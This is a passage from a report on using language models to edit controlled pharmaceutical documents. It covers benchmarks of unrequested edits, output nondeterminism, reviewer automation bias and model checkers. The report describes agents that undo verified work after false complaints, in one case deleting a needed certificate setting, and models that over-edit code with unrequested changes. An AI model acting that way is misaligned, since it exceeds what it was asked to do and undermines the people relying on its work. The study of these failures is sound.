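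Suppose 5 per cent of a model's drafts contain a serious unrequested change, and reviewers miss one in five of those. These rates are invented for illustration, and a company would have to measure its own. One revision in 100 would then take effect with such an error. A procedure that goes through 20 revisions would have about an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of picking up at least one. A company that revises 500 procedures a year could expect about five.

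A company can find some of the unrequested changes that review missed by occasionally comparing the current version of a document with one from several revisions ago and matching every difference to a change request made in between. This takes fairly little work. Any difference without a request is an error, whether a model or a person made it.

### How far the benchmark applies to a change request

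DELEGATE-52 probably overstates the danger of a change like the one to step 14, because its tasks deliberately rework much of the document and step 14 needs only one new number. Laban and colleagues found that in single round trips by GPT 5.2, scores were lower on tasks that involved splitting, merging or classifying content and higher on those that involved manipulating short strings of text. But the correlations were weak, all below 0.1, and came from one model, so they do not show that local edits are safe.

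The tools were also basic. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published after the paper had attracted attention, describes the benchmark as a stress test and its tool set-up as unrepresentative of commercial systems. Microsoft sells such systems, but the point is fair because a product can check the result after every edit. Some designs go further. *RevGuard* (2026), for example, uses edit contracts to check whether a write is authorised for the current version of the document.

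In other ways the benchmark is easier than real document control. Its documents are short and in plain text, while many procedures are long Word files with tables, headers and numbered steps. GPT 5.2 also did worse on ordinary prose than on repetitive, structured text, and procedures contain a lot of prose. The scores may overstate how well the models edit, because in about one step in six the model carried out only part of the edit, and a partial edit is probably easier to reverse.

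The scores are also dated. The newest OpenAI model in the test, GPT 5.4, came out in March 2026, 16 months after the GPT 4o version that scored 14.7. Newer models would probably lose less, but as of early December 2026 there does not appear to be a published rerun on them.

### Small edits to office files

More recently, *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) tested three commercial agents on 170 tasks that involved editing existing spreadsheets, presentations and Word documents. The study checked separately whether an agent made the required change and whether it left everything else alone. One of the agents was OpenAI's Codex, with a model labelled gpt-6-sol.

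The 50 easy tasks are the closest to step 14. Each calls for a local change to one file, such as a new date, value or heading. Codex made all 50 changes correctly, but the checking software accepted only 42 of the files. In the other eight, all spreadsheets, a hidden worksheet had become visible. If such a spreadsheet were used as a batch record, the hidden sheet could hold limits that operators are not supposed to edit, and a reviewer who compared only the cell contents would miss the change. The software accepted 43 files from one of the other agents and 29 from the third.

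Codex did less well when a change affected several parts of a file or more than one file, passing 44 of 70 medium tasks. In five of the 26 it failed, it made every required update correctly but also changed something it should have left alone. No agent passed any of the 50 hard tasks, which required consistent changes across a spreadsheet, a presentation and a long document.

The hard files may still have been useful despite scoring zero, because a single failed check was enough to reject a file and some of the checks were too strict. In one medium task, the software rejected a chart value because it was more precise than the rounded reference answer. No independent human reviewers have confirmed the verdicts. The agents also had different numbers of attempts, so the results are a poor basis for ranking them.

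A model can also change too little. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) changed one fact in artificial research papers and measured whether models updated the sentences that depended on it. If a dataset shrinks from 215 documents to 80, for example, a later reference to "a few hundred items" is no longer true. The models updated nearly all the sentences that repeated the number. The best of the five systems updated about 70 per cent of the sentences that only implied it, and the worst about 15 per cent.

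When the mixing time in step 14 rises to 30 minutes, a sentence such as "two batches can be blended in an hour" could become false. Unless the change request covers that sentence, a model that notices the problem should leave the sentence alone and report the problem, so that the requester can extend the request. Even a correct update would be an unrequested change that nobody has assessed.

People make mistakes in this work too. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared agents and people at restoring the formatting of one item in a real Word document. When the instructions listed every change, the best agent got everything right in 62.9 per cent of tasks and people in 50.0 per cent. These tasks tested formatting rather than wording, and long lists of settings are tedious for anyone, so people may do better or worse when they edit a procedure.

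### Over-editing in code

Programmers have studied unrequested changes most closely, because they can plant a fault and know the smallest repair. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small faults into each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to fix them. Half of the repairs required changing a single token.

In one case, a one-line change was enough to pass all the tests, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks that nobody had requested. Its version also passed, so a company that tested only whether the program worked would not have noticed the extra changes.

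Zhu and colleagues measured over-editing as the share of a function's tokens that a model changed beyond the smallest repair. The average was 0.195, or about a fifth, but models varied widely. With high reasoning, GPT-5.5 fixed 82 per cent of the functions, but its unnecessary edits were more than four times as large as Claude Opus 4.7's. More reasoning helped only some models, and larger models did not reliably make smaller edits.

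When the researchers asked models to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average for unnecessary edits fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. Training can reduce unnecessary edits further. When the researchers trained a small model with a reward for repairs that were both correct and small, its average was 0.050, compared with 0.189 when they rewarded correctness alone.

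A company that uses a model to edit procedures should therefore tell the model to preserve the original wording, which takes almost no effort. It should not rely on this instruction, because two thirds of the excess changes remained when the instruction was given.

Among 530 of the largest over-edits to code, 64 per cent added general checks or fallbacks, 63 per cent solved the problem again in a different way, and 35 per cent changed what the function returned or did. A model that edits procedures in the same way might add a verification step or rewrite a sequence that already worked. It is unknown whether this would happen as often, because code and procedures are different kinds of text. Procedures also lack the tests that programmers can run to check whether a rewritten function still works.

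### Agents that undo correct work

An agent may also make a harmful change because someone wrongly tells it that its earlier work was a mistake. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested this with 365 tasks. In each, the agent's work was correct and the agent had evidence to support it. The agent then received a claim, in a message, file or other input, that the work had caused a later problem. It could not access the facts that would have settled the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more evidence.

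Of the 14 models, Claude Sonnet 5 damaged correct work least often, in 12.5 per cent of runs, and MiniMax-M2.7 most often, in 60 per cent. GPT-5.6-Sol did so in 48 per cent. In one run, an infrastructure manager blamed an approved certificate setting for a fault on a website. GPT-5.6-Sol deleted the setting after acknowledging that the site needed it for secure connections and that there was no replacement certificate.

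Stronger models often damaged correct work even when they had evidence that it was correct. Claude Opus 5 did so in about 20 per cent of runs, and in more than half of those it had first cited the evidence. Accusations from people in authority did more harm on average than other kinds of pressure. The software around the model also affected the rate of damage, with Grok-4.5 damaging the work in 27 per cent of runs in one agent program and 43 per cent in another.

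Something similar could easily happen to step 14. Suppose that, a week after the change, a production manager tells the agent that the new mixing time has ruined a batch and asks it to sort out the problem. If the agent can edit the draft library, it may change 30 back to 20. Change control is a good defence against this because a complaint is not a change request, so an agent that can edit only under an open request would have to pass the complaint on to a person.

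Mao and colleagues tested a similar rule, which told agents to present new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. In tests of two models, the rule reduced the rate of damage from 42 per cent to 13 per cent. Software that blocked irreversible actions when the agent appeared to be giving in reduced the rate to 11 per cent.

The study covers only false accusations, so an agent that ignored every complaint would get a perfect score. Such an agent would be dangerous in practice. The pharmacist in Adelaide, for example, was right to question the leukaemia protocol, even though the consultant defended it. A company that teaches an agent to resist complaints should also test whether it passes on valid ones.

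### Errors that matter in a controlled text

A count of unrequested changes gives a lost comma the same weight as a lost warning. Five classes of error in a controlled document deserve separate attention because each can change what people do.

| Error | Example in a blending procedure | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Altered value | A speed of 12 rpm becomes 21 rpm | In DELEGATE-52, leading models altered more content than they deleted |
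| Softened obligation | "The operator shall stop the blender" becomes "should stop" | None of these studies counts it separately |
| Lost warning or condition | "If the powder is dry" disappears from the start of a step | In Wu and Wu's test, an agent updated a payment deadline but dropped the condition that the invoice be valid |
| Broken cross-reference | "Return to step 12" now leads to the wrong step | *LEDGER* (2026), a system for editing long documents, treats keeping references intact as a core difficulty |
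| Invented requirement | A new step tells the operator to weigh the blend twice | Most of the largest over-edits in code added checks or fallbacks |

Some of these errors are harder to see than others. An altered value or a lost warning appears in a diff, although a reviewer still has to recognise that it matters. A broken cross-reference may not appear at all. If a model inserts a step before step 12, an unchanged instruction to "return to step 12" now sends the reader to the wrong step. Ordinary software can find many broken references by comparing the target of each reference before and after the edit.

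An invented requirement is easy to see but easy to accept, because an extra check looks like good practice. Staff then create a deviation every time they skip the check, and if they carry it out, the company pays for work that nobody decided was necessary.

Softened obligations are the least studied of the five classes, and general similarity measures are unlikely to reveal them. A 5,000-word procedure in which one "shall" has become "should" keeps 99.98 per cent of its original words. A company can test for this error itself by running a model on past change requests and having software list every "shall", "must" and "do not" that has changed or disappeared. It should record the results for each class separately, since a model that never alters a number may still weaken an instruction.

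## Whether the same request must give the same result

Commercial language models often give different results for the same request. This matters little for a draft that people will review and approve, because the approved text stays fixed. It matters more when a model checks or searches documents. This variation also makes the effects of a model update hard to measure.

### Why identical requests give different results

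The best-known reason the same request can give different results is random sampling, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, but the text still often varies because the probabilities can change slightly from one run to the next.

The results change because computers round numbers, and the rounded sum depends on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains this with numbers that have only three significant digits. Suppose a computer with that limit adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, the exact answer of 1,234 rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

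Real chips keep more digits, but a language model does a vast number of additions for each token. Higher precision makes the differences smaller but doesn't guarantee identical results, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Usually the differences have no effect, because the most probable token stays the most probable. But if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that the rest of the text can then diverge, since each token depends on the ones before it.

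The order of addition changes mainly because of batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the number of requests in a batch depends on how busy the server is. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the software divides up the additions differently for different batch sizes. The same model could therefore respond to the same request to change step 14 with one draft on a busy afternoon and a different one at night. Other users' text does not leak into the draft.

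Output can also vary in models that send each token through only a few specialised parts of the network, since other requests in the batch can affect which parts a token goes through (*DiFR*, 2025). The type of graphics chip (GPU) and the number of chips sharing the work can also alter the output, according to *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025).

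Thinking Machines measured how much answers to the same request vary by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth. There, 992 of the 1,000 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are true, but a similar variation between "shall" and "should" would change what a procedure requires.

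### How batch-invariant inference works

Batch-invariant inference is a way of running a trained model in which the software adds numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests it is processing. To combine 1,000 values, ordinary software might divide them into four groups of 250, then use a different number of groups when the load changes. The batch-invariant version always uses groups of 256, with the last 232 values in a smaller group, so the load doesn't affect the sum. With this method, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

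The fixed order makes the software slower, because it can no longer use the fastest arrangement for each batch. In an early test by Thinking Machines, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds instead of 26. The method has since spread to widely used programs that run models and handle requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes its adoption in SGLang, and vLLM offers it as an experimental feature.

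Batch invariance removes only the effect of batching. To get identical output, a company also has to turn off random sampling and keep the same model, serving software and type of chip. It can do all of this on its own server, but with a hosted model it depends on the provider.

### Repeated assessments of device documents

*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (Suzuki, 2026) measured how much commercial models' answers vary when they assess the same regulatory documents repeatedly. In October 2026, Suzuki gave models public FDA documents about blood glucose meters and one requirement from FDA guidance at a time. The models had to label each requirement "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", explain why, and quote their evidence. The study did not test editing or whether the answers were correct.

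Suzuki tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each through two routes, such as Anthropic's own service and Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock. Each of these 14 deployments received the same 70 prompts five times a day on two consecutive days. The prompts ranged from about 12,000 to 500,000 characters.

None of the 14 deployments gave identical output for every prompt. Twelve changed the label for at least one prompt, ten of them within a single day and two only between the two days. The table shows how many of the 70 prompts gave more than one result on the first day, for six of the deployments and a model that Suzuki ran on a separate server.

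| Deployment | Label changed | Cited passages changed | Any part of the output changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| Gemma 4 31B, self-hosted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

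In one case, the guidance called for a study with at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level with each meter. Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" in one run, "Not satisfied" in another and "Cannot determine" in the other three. In the two runs where it reached a verdict, it quoted different studies from the same document.

In 12 of the 14 deployments, the passages cited as evidence changed on more prompts than the label did, up to three times as many. An expert who checks a model's assessment starts from the passages it quotes, so two experts given the same label but different passages could reach different conclusions.

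How much a model's output varied could also depend on the route used to reach it. Claude Haiku 4.5 varied much more through Anthropic's own service than through Bedrock, with the same version and settings. The difference in labels could be due to chance, but the differences in passages and whole outputs were too large for that. Suzuki found no clear difference between routes in the first day's results for the other six models.

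Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same label in all five runs on a given day, but on the second day the label changed for one prompt sent through one route and two sent through the other. A company that tested on only one day would have concluded that the labels were stable.

Much of the variation may be due to ordinary sampling. Suzuki asked for temperature 0, but eight deployments rejected the setting, and Google's models ignore it, according to Google's documentation. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0, and its results still varied. Suzuki measured the deployments as a customer would and does not attribute the variation to particular causes.

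Reducing the model's reasoning and shortening the prompts did little to make its output more consistent. In eight deployments, Suzuki could reduce how much the model reasons before answering, and in seven of them the label then changed on more prompts. Much shorter prompts, of up to 8,700 characters, made three deployments fully consistent for a day, but nine still changed their output on almost every prompt.

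Even a zero in the table does not prove that a deployment is stable. If a result has a 45 per cent chance of changing on each run, five runs will show no change about 5 per cent of the time.

These figures can't be converted into a rate for edits. A patch that replaces "20" with "30" has a few tokens and one correct value, so it probably varies less than a written assessment. A model that rewrites the whole procedure generates thousands of tokens, and a near-tie between candidates for any of them could change the wording.

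### A self-hosted system that gave identical results

The self-hosted model, Gemma 4 31B, ran with batch-invariant inference on a single GPU. All 700 of its outputs over two days were byte-for-byte identical.

Suzuki tested whether batch invariance was responsible by sending the prompts from eight sources at once, with the feature on and then off. With it on, all 350 outputs were identical. With it off, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the label varied on five. The feature increased the total time by 18 per cent, from 55.9 to 65.9 minutes. This test is stronger evidence about causes than the commercial results, because only one setting changed. A second open-weight model showed the same pattern, but a third could not run in batch-invariant mode at all.

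Suzuki then tested a complete system for assessing documents. It extracts the text, reads scanned pages with character recognition, divides the text into passages and selects the six most relevant. Gemma then writes an assessment, and ordinary software checks that the quotations appear in the source. Suzuki ran the system on 337 files, which produced 776 assessments, and repeated the whole process under different conditions, including after interruptions, with the files in reverse order, on another day and on another machine with the same GPU model. Every stage produced identical output each time. Four runs on documents about infusion pumps also matched one another.

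Fixing only the language model would not have been enough. When Suzuki switched off batch invariance for the character-recognition software, the extracted text changed in 13 of 42 documents with scanned pages. A drug maker that feeds scanned batch records to a model could have the same problem.

Switching to a different GPU model changed 34 of the 776 labels, and a second machine with that GPU reproduced the new results exactly. Both set-ups were perfectly repeatable but gave different labels, so identical results on one set-up do not show that a borderline label is reliable.

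Suzuki works for GFLOPS, which funded the study and sells the system, and is the inventor on a patent application for it. Nobody outside the company has reproduced the results. The measurements of commercial models do not depend on the company's product, but a test for byte-identical output suits a product designed to pass it. Suzuki acknowledges that no regulation requires byte-identical output and that it is not sufficient for validation.

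### Whether a varying model can be validated

The strongest argument for requiring identical results is that they let a company see what a model update changed. Suppose a company reruns 70 assessments after an update and finds that seven labels are different. In Suzuki's test, two runs of the same prompt by GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's own service gave different labels about 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, about seven labels would differ even without an update, so the company could not tell which differences the update had caused. With a deterministic system, every difference comes from the update, so the company can list and review the affected assessments.

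A company can still validate a model whose output varies by measuring its error rate and setting a limit, as drug makers do for variable laboratory methods. It would need about 2,300 test edits with each version of the model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in unrequested changes from 1 per cent of edits to 2 per cent, at the usual level of statistical significance. Software can run and compare that many edits. The test would show whether the model had become worse overall, but not which earlier results would now be different.

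Once a document is in force, the company doesn't need to know whether the same request would give the same result. If the quality unit approved 30 minutes in step 14 based on the blending tests, it doesn't matter whether the model would write the same draft today.

Klimas's reply that people vary too also applies here. Two qualified authors could easily describe the change to step 14 in different words, and so might one author on different days. But a company knows when a new author joins, while a hosted model can change without the company noticing.

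Variation can also be useful, because disagreement between runs is a sign of uncertainty. An expert who saw Claude Opus 5.5 give three different labels in five runs would know to look closely at the requirement. A deterministic system would give one of those labels every time, so the expert would not see the disagreement. Suzuki replies that a company can get the same signal from a deterministic system by varying its configuration.

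EMA may still relax the draft annex's requirement for identical outputs. According to Suzuki, the agency published a report on 2 October 2026 about its June workshop.

### Which jobs need repeatable results

Variation is easiest to justify in drafting, because operators follow only the approved text. The company should still test the model several times on the same change requests, because one good draft is weak evidence that the next will be good.

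Checking a draft is different, and is the job closest to Suzuki's study. Suppose a model checks whether the new mixing time conflicts with a time limit elsewhere in the procedure. If it reports a conflict in one run and none in the next, a hurried author can repeat the check until the warning disappears. Approval does not solve this, because the approver may never learn about the first result. The company needs either a deterministic checker or a rule that every run counts and a person must resolve any warning.

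A model searching for documents affected by a change may list the batch record in one run and omit it in another. The company may not notice the omission until an operator follows the old time in it. Repeatability alone would not help, since a deterministic model that misses the batch record will miss it every time. Running a varying model several times and combining the lists may find more documents, but with more false leads.

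Two summaries of the same change can leave out different things. The approver sees only one, so the company should keep that exact summary and show the diff beside it.

Approval still belongs to a person, however consistent the model is.

### Putting the model itself under change control

A company that uses a model to edit controlled documents should treat the model as a controlled item too. The duty to revalidate software after relevant changes already supports this. Clause 10.2 of the PIC/S draft annex goes further and calls for effective measures to detect any unauthorised change to a tested model. The draft would not allow language models in critical work, but the clause is sensible for other uses.

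The model's name alone does not identify what the company tested, as the two routes to Claude Haiku 4.5 show. The record should also include the exact version, provider, route, standing instructions, and settings such as temperature and the amount of reasoning. For a self-hosted model, it should list the serving software and its settings, the GPU model, and the driver version.

Where the provider allows it, the company should pin the version by requesting a specific release instead of the newest one. Even then, the provider may supply a different model. From 4 to 8 October 2026, requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash through Google's Gemini API returned that model. On 13 October, the same request returned Gemini 3.6 Flash, while Google's other route still supplied the old version. Google had announced the switch in its release notes on 8 October, but a company that did not read them would have had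 a new model in a validated process. Software can catch this by comparing the version named in each response with the approved one and stopping if they differ.

A hosted model's behaviour can change while its version name stays the same. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed some labels overnight without a change of name, and Suzuki cites other such cases. The company can detect these changes by, for example, sending a fixed set of test requests every week and comparing the results with earlier ones. If the model gives varying results for the same request, the company has to look for a shift in the error rate.

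Much of this is hard for a company that doesn't run the model itself. EMA asked experts at its workshop how companies can keep supplier changes visible when they use AI through the cloud.

Providers also retire old versions, often with only a few months' notice. The EU requires makers of medical devices to keep technical documentation for at least ten years, or 15 for implantable devices, so the records will usually outlast the model. A company that needs to reproduce old results has to archive the model, its software and its drivers, and may still be unable to get the right GPU. A company that uses the model only for drafting can keep the old drafts and plan for a replacement model.

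Self-hosting gives the company control over updates, but it limits the choice of model. One of the three open-weight models in Suzuki's test could not run in batch-invariant mode, and Suzuki did not compare Gemma's accuracy with that of the commercial models. A company that chose a model only for its repeatable results might get a worse editor.

### What to retest after a change

The amount of retesting should depend on what changed and what the model does. The first column of the table lists changes a company is likely to face, and the last column suggests a reasonable minimum for each.

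| Change | Evidence that it can matter | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Models differ widely in how much they vary and over-edit | The full set of test edits, several times each |
| Same model through another route | Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 31 outputs through one route and 2 through the other | Repeated runs, on more than one day |
| Less reasoning | Labels changed on more prompts in seven of eight deployments | The full set, as for a new version |
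| New instructions | Asking models to preserve code cut unnecessary edits by about a third in the study by Zhu and colleagues | Unrequested changes, and whether the model still makes the requested ones |
| Another GPU model | 34 of 776 labels changed | The full set, with a person looking at each difference |
| Serving software settings | A lower limit on the text processed in one step changed up to 167 of 776 outputs | The full set, under a realistic load |
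| New use or site | A tool trained on a sterile factory's data rated risks too low at a packaging site | Examples from the new use or site |

Server load matters because some faults appear only when the server is busy. When Suzuki lowered the limit in the sixth row and sent one request at a time, every output stayed the same. Outputs differed only with eight or more requests at once, so a company that tested the new setting on an idle server would have missed the differences.

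A change of use can be easy to overlook because the model stays the same. After the problem at the packaging site, the company that Pharmaceutical Online described began requiring a formal change and an assessment before anyone used the tool at a site whose data it had not been trained on. The same rule would suit a tablet maker whose model has edited only blending procedures and is about to start editing cleaning procedures.

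## Whether reviewers catch a model's errors

Professionals who review drafts miss many of the errors in them. In the two studies closest to document control, doctors missed between half and three quarters of the errors. Neither study tested quality reviewers on a revised procedure, and quality reviewers can compare the draft with an approved version, which should help a great deal. But every set of rules for controlled documents relies heavily on human approval, so a company needs to know how many errors its own reviewers miss.

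### Why one wrong value is hard to see

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake that result from automation bias, or relying too much on a machine's output. People accept the machine's errors, or they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. A reviewer makes the first mistake by approving a draft of step 14 that wrongly gives the mixing time as 13 minutes. A reviewer makes the second when a model's list of affected documents leaves out the batch record and the reviewer doesn't notice the omission.

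*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who studied automation in aviation, medicine and the military and attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention. On that account, a busy reviewer looks least closely at whatever is usually correct.

If a model writes "Mix for 13 minutes" instead of "Mix for 30 minutes", a reviewer has to check the change request to catch the error, because both sentences read equally well. Typos and clumsy phrasing can warn a reviewer that an author was careless, but a language model's text rarely contains either. Its fluency may therefore make reviewers less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, calls this effect plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

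Wrong numbers are also common. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts confirmed 59 errors in AI systems' answers based on European heart guidelines. Of these, 25 were wrong numerical thresholds, and only about one in ten was an invented attribution, which a reader might spot more easily.

### What professionals miss

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in the text they reviewed. The physicians caught false statements and omissions at about the same rate.

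Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, had three clinicians compare AI-written medical summaries with the original records and mark important content that the model had left out. In 38 reviews without software assistance, the clinicians found 50.4 per cent of the omissions and averaged 11.4 minutes per review. Some of the omissions counted as missed may be differences of opinion, because a language model prepared the answer key and doctors do not fully agree on what is important enough to include.

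Reviewers also differ widely in how many errors they catch. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues in which twelve radiologists looked for missing words that a reader could detect from the text alone. The best found 92 per cent and the worst 42 per cent, so a company that tests one good reviewer learns little about the others.

Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by a model's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3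 to 45.5 per cent.

Wrong advice did much less harm in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of experts who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts abandoned a correct initial judgement because of wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7 per cent. The two results are not directly comparable, because the 560 include cases in which the advice was right. But the tissue experts had their own estimate to compare with the AI's, which may have protected them. Under time pressure, they did not give in to wrong advice more often, though their errors appeared to be larger when they did.

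A quality reviewer who checks the change to step 14 with a complete diff has only a few lines to read, and should do much better than the doctors did. Someone reviewing a new 40-page procedure has a task much more like the doctors'. A company can measure how many errors reviewers catch in each case by planting errors in test drafts, as Drapeau suggests, but it needs to plant a fair number. If reviewers find 16 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent.

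### Whether a second reviewer is independent

Two people who review the same draft tend to miss the same errors, even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 per cent of errors. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same error 9 per cent of the time. But if each misses 5 per cent of the easier half and 55 per cent of the harder half, each still misses 30 per cent overall, while both miss about 15 per cent. The second reviewer may also read less carefully because the first has already signed.

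*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a US court case in which a lawyer filed a document that referred to non-existent court decisions. The trial court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later vacated. The judge had no stake in the lawyer's argument, but independence does little to help a reviewer who checks only the author's text. Looking up the decisions would have exposed the error.

The pharmacist in the Adelaide leukaemia case compared two texts and noticed the discrepancy, but a consultant then wrongly confirmed the protocol. A second check therefore needs a rule for disagreements, for example that nobody may settle one without opening the original source, which in Adelaide was the specialist group's recommendation.

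The European guidance on aircraft maintenance recommends a practical demonstration of modified instructions. A mechanic who has to carry out every step may discover a missing one that two readers overlooked. For the same reason, a tablet maker could have an operator walk through a new procedure at the blender.

For ordinary changes, reviewers can gain some independence by deciding what they expect before they see the draft. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI's recommendation when they had to make their own decision first. The approver of step 14 could read the change request and the blending results, then write down "20 becomes 30 in step 14, plus the revision details" before opening the diff, where any other change would need an explanation.

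### Diffs, summaries and flags

*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that nothing in the text of an AI-written legal document points to what is missing. Reading a draft of a controlled document cannot reveal omissions for the same reason, which is a strong reason to give reviewers a diff instead of a clean copy. If the model dropped a warning from an approved procedure, the diff shows the warning as deleted. A new procedure has no earlier version, so its reviewers need a separate list of what it must contain.

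Ordinary software should produce the diff. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, a test that gave models an original document and an edited one side by side. The models found insertions well, but scored on average 56.9 per cent lower for omissions.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses a mathematical model of checking to predict that diffs and similar aids reduce both missed errors and total time spent. This prediction presumably fails when the diff is too long. If a language model has reworded 300 sentences to change one value, the reviewer should reject the draft rather than search it.

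Reviewers also like a summary of the changes, but a persuasive one can mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions with and without a model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent with help. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, they adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time instead of 34, but resisted wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time instead of 92.

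A summary by the model that drafted the change could have a similar effect, and would probably repeat any misunderstanding behind the draft. It is safer to have software list the changes from the diff and a person explain the reason for them. If a second model writes the summary, it should work from the diff, without access to the first model's account.

Software can also check values against their source before anyone reviews the draft, as Suzuki's system does with quotations. For a procedure, it could extract every number and unit from the draft, compare them with the approved version and the change request, and flag any difference the request does not explain. This would catch "13 minutes" in step 14. If the check ignored step numbers, it could miss "30 minutes" placed in the wrong step, and no such check can detect an error in the request itself.

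Flags direct reviewers' attention to errors. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) planted 13 critical errors, such as inverted numbers and negated statements, in machine translations that professional translators then corrected. Translators who saw suspicious words highlighted corrected 16 to 20 per cent more of these errors than those who saw plain text. Most of these translators still said the highlights had not helped them find errors, and several found them distracting because the marked words were often correct.

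Flagging an error does not guarantee that anyone corrects it. When Bedi and colleagues added flags to the medical summaries, the share of omissions marked by the clinician or the software rose from 50.4 to 79.0 per cent, with no increase in time. But that figure counts every omission the software flagged, even if the clinician ignored it. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose only to 60.3 per cent, which could be due to chance, and the edited summaries improved by similar amounts with and without flags, according to automated scoring. A document system should therefore make the reviewer accept or reject each flag before signing.

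### A second model as checker

Asking another model whether an edited document still means the same as the original is a poor test. Laban and colleagues tried this on results from DELEGATE-52, comparing the scores from their field-specific programs with those from several generic measures of similarity, including GPT 5.4 as a judge.

The judge was the best of the generic measures. But on about 4,600 harder cases, in which the two texts were of similar length, its ratings correlated at only 0.474 with the field-specific scores. It therefore accounted for about 22 per cent (0.474 squared) of the variation in how the documents ranked. This is the basis for the paper's statement that generic measures capture at most 25 per cent of the variance. On the full sample, which included texts that were obviously cut short, the correlation was 0.634, so the judge accounted for about 40 per cent of the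 variation.

The judge also tended to overrate documents that looked like the original but contained serious errors, and a procedure with one wrong mixing time would be such a document.

Model judges are particularly poor at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs on pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when it was an omission, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

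Judges did better when they first listed the facts established in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. The best version of this method caught 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of the complete ones. On real notes from commercial products, the same settings flagged 44 per cent of those in which earlier checks had found nothing wrong, so a company would have to tune such a checker on its own documents. For a procedure, the list could contain every warning, limit and "shall" in the approved version. Exact matching would find most of them in the edited version, leaving the model to judge only those whose wording had changed.

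Several checkers together find more errors than one does. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that none found were all deletions. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which also add up when a company combines checkers. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, 235 of the automatic checker's 606 flags were mistaken.

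Whether a model catches errors also depends on its instructions. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, models told to audit cancer guidelines found a median of 16.5 formal errors per document, as well as inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. When asked to draft updates, the models tended to copy existing errors, including an invalid clinical trial number. Checking should therefore be a separate request rather than an extra line in the drafting instructions.

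The checker's instructions should not understate how often the drafting model makes errors. Lijo had a model check nine figures in each of a series of AI-written financial briefs. When the instructions understated the drafting model's error rate by a factor of ten, the checker verified seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs. It let none through when given the true rate.

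A second model can give an expert a useful list of questions, especially about contradictions between documents. It is much less suitable for deciding which drafts the expert can skip, because it is likely to miss what a draft leaves out.

### What happens when drafting becomes cheap

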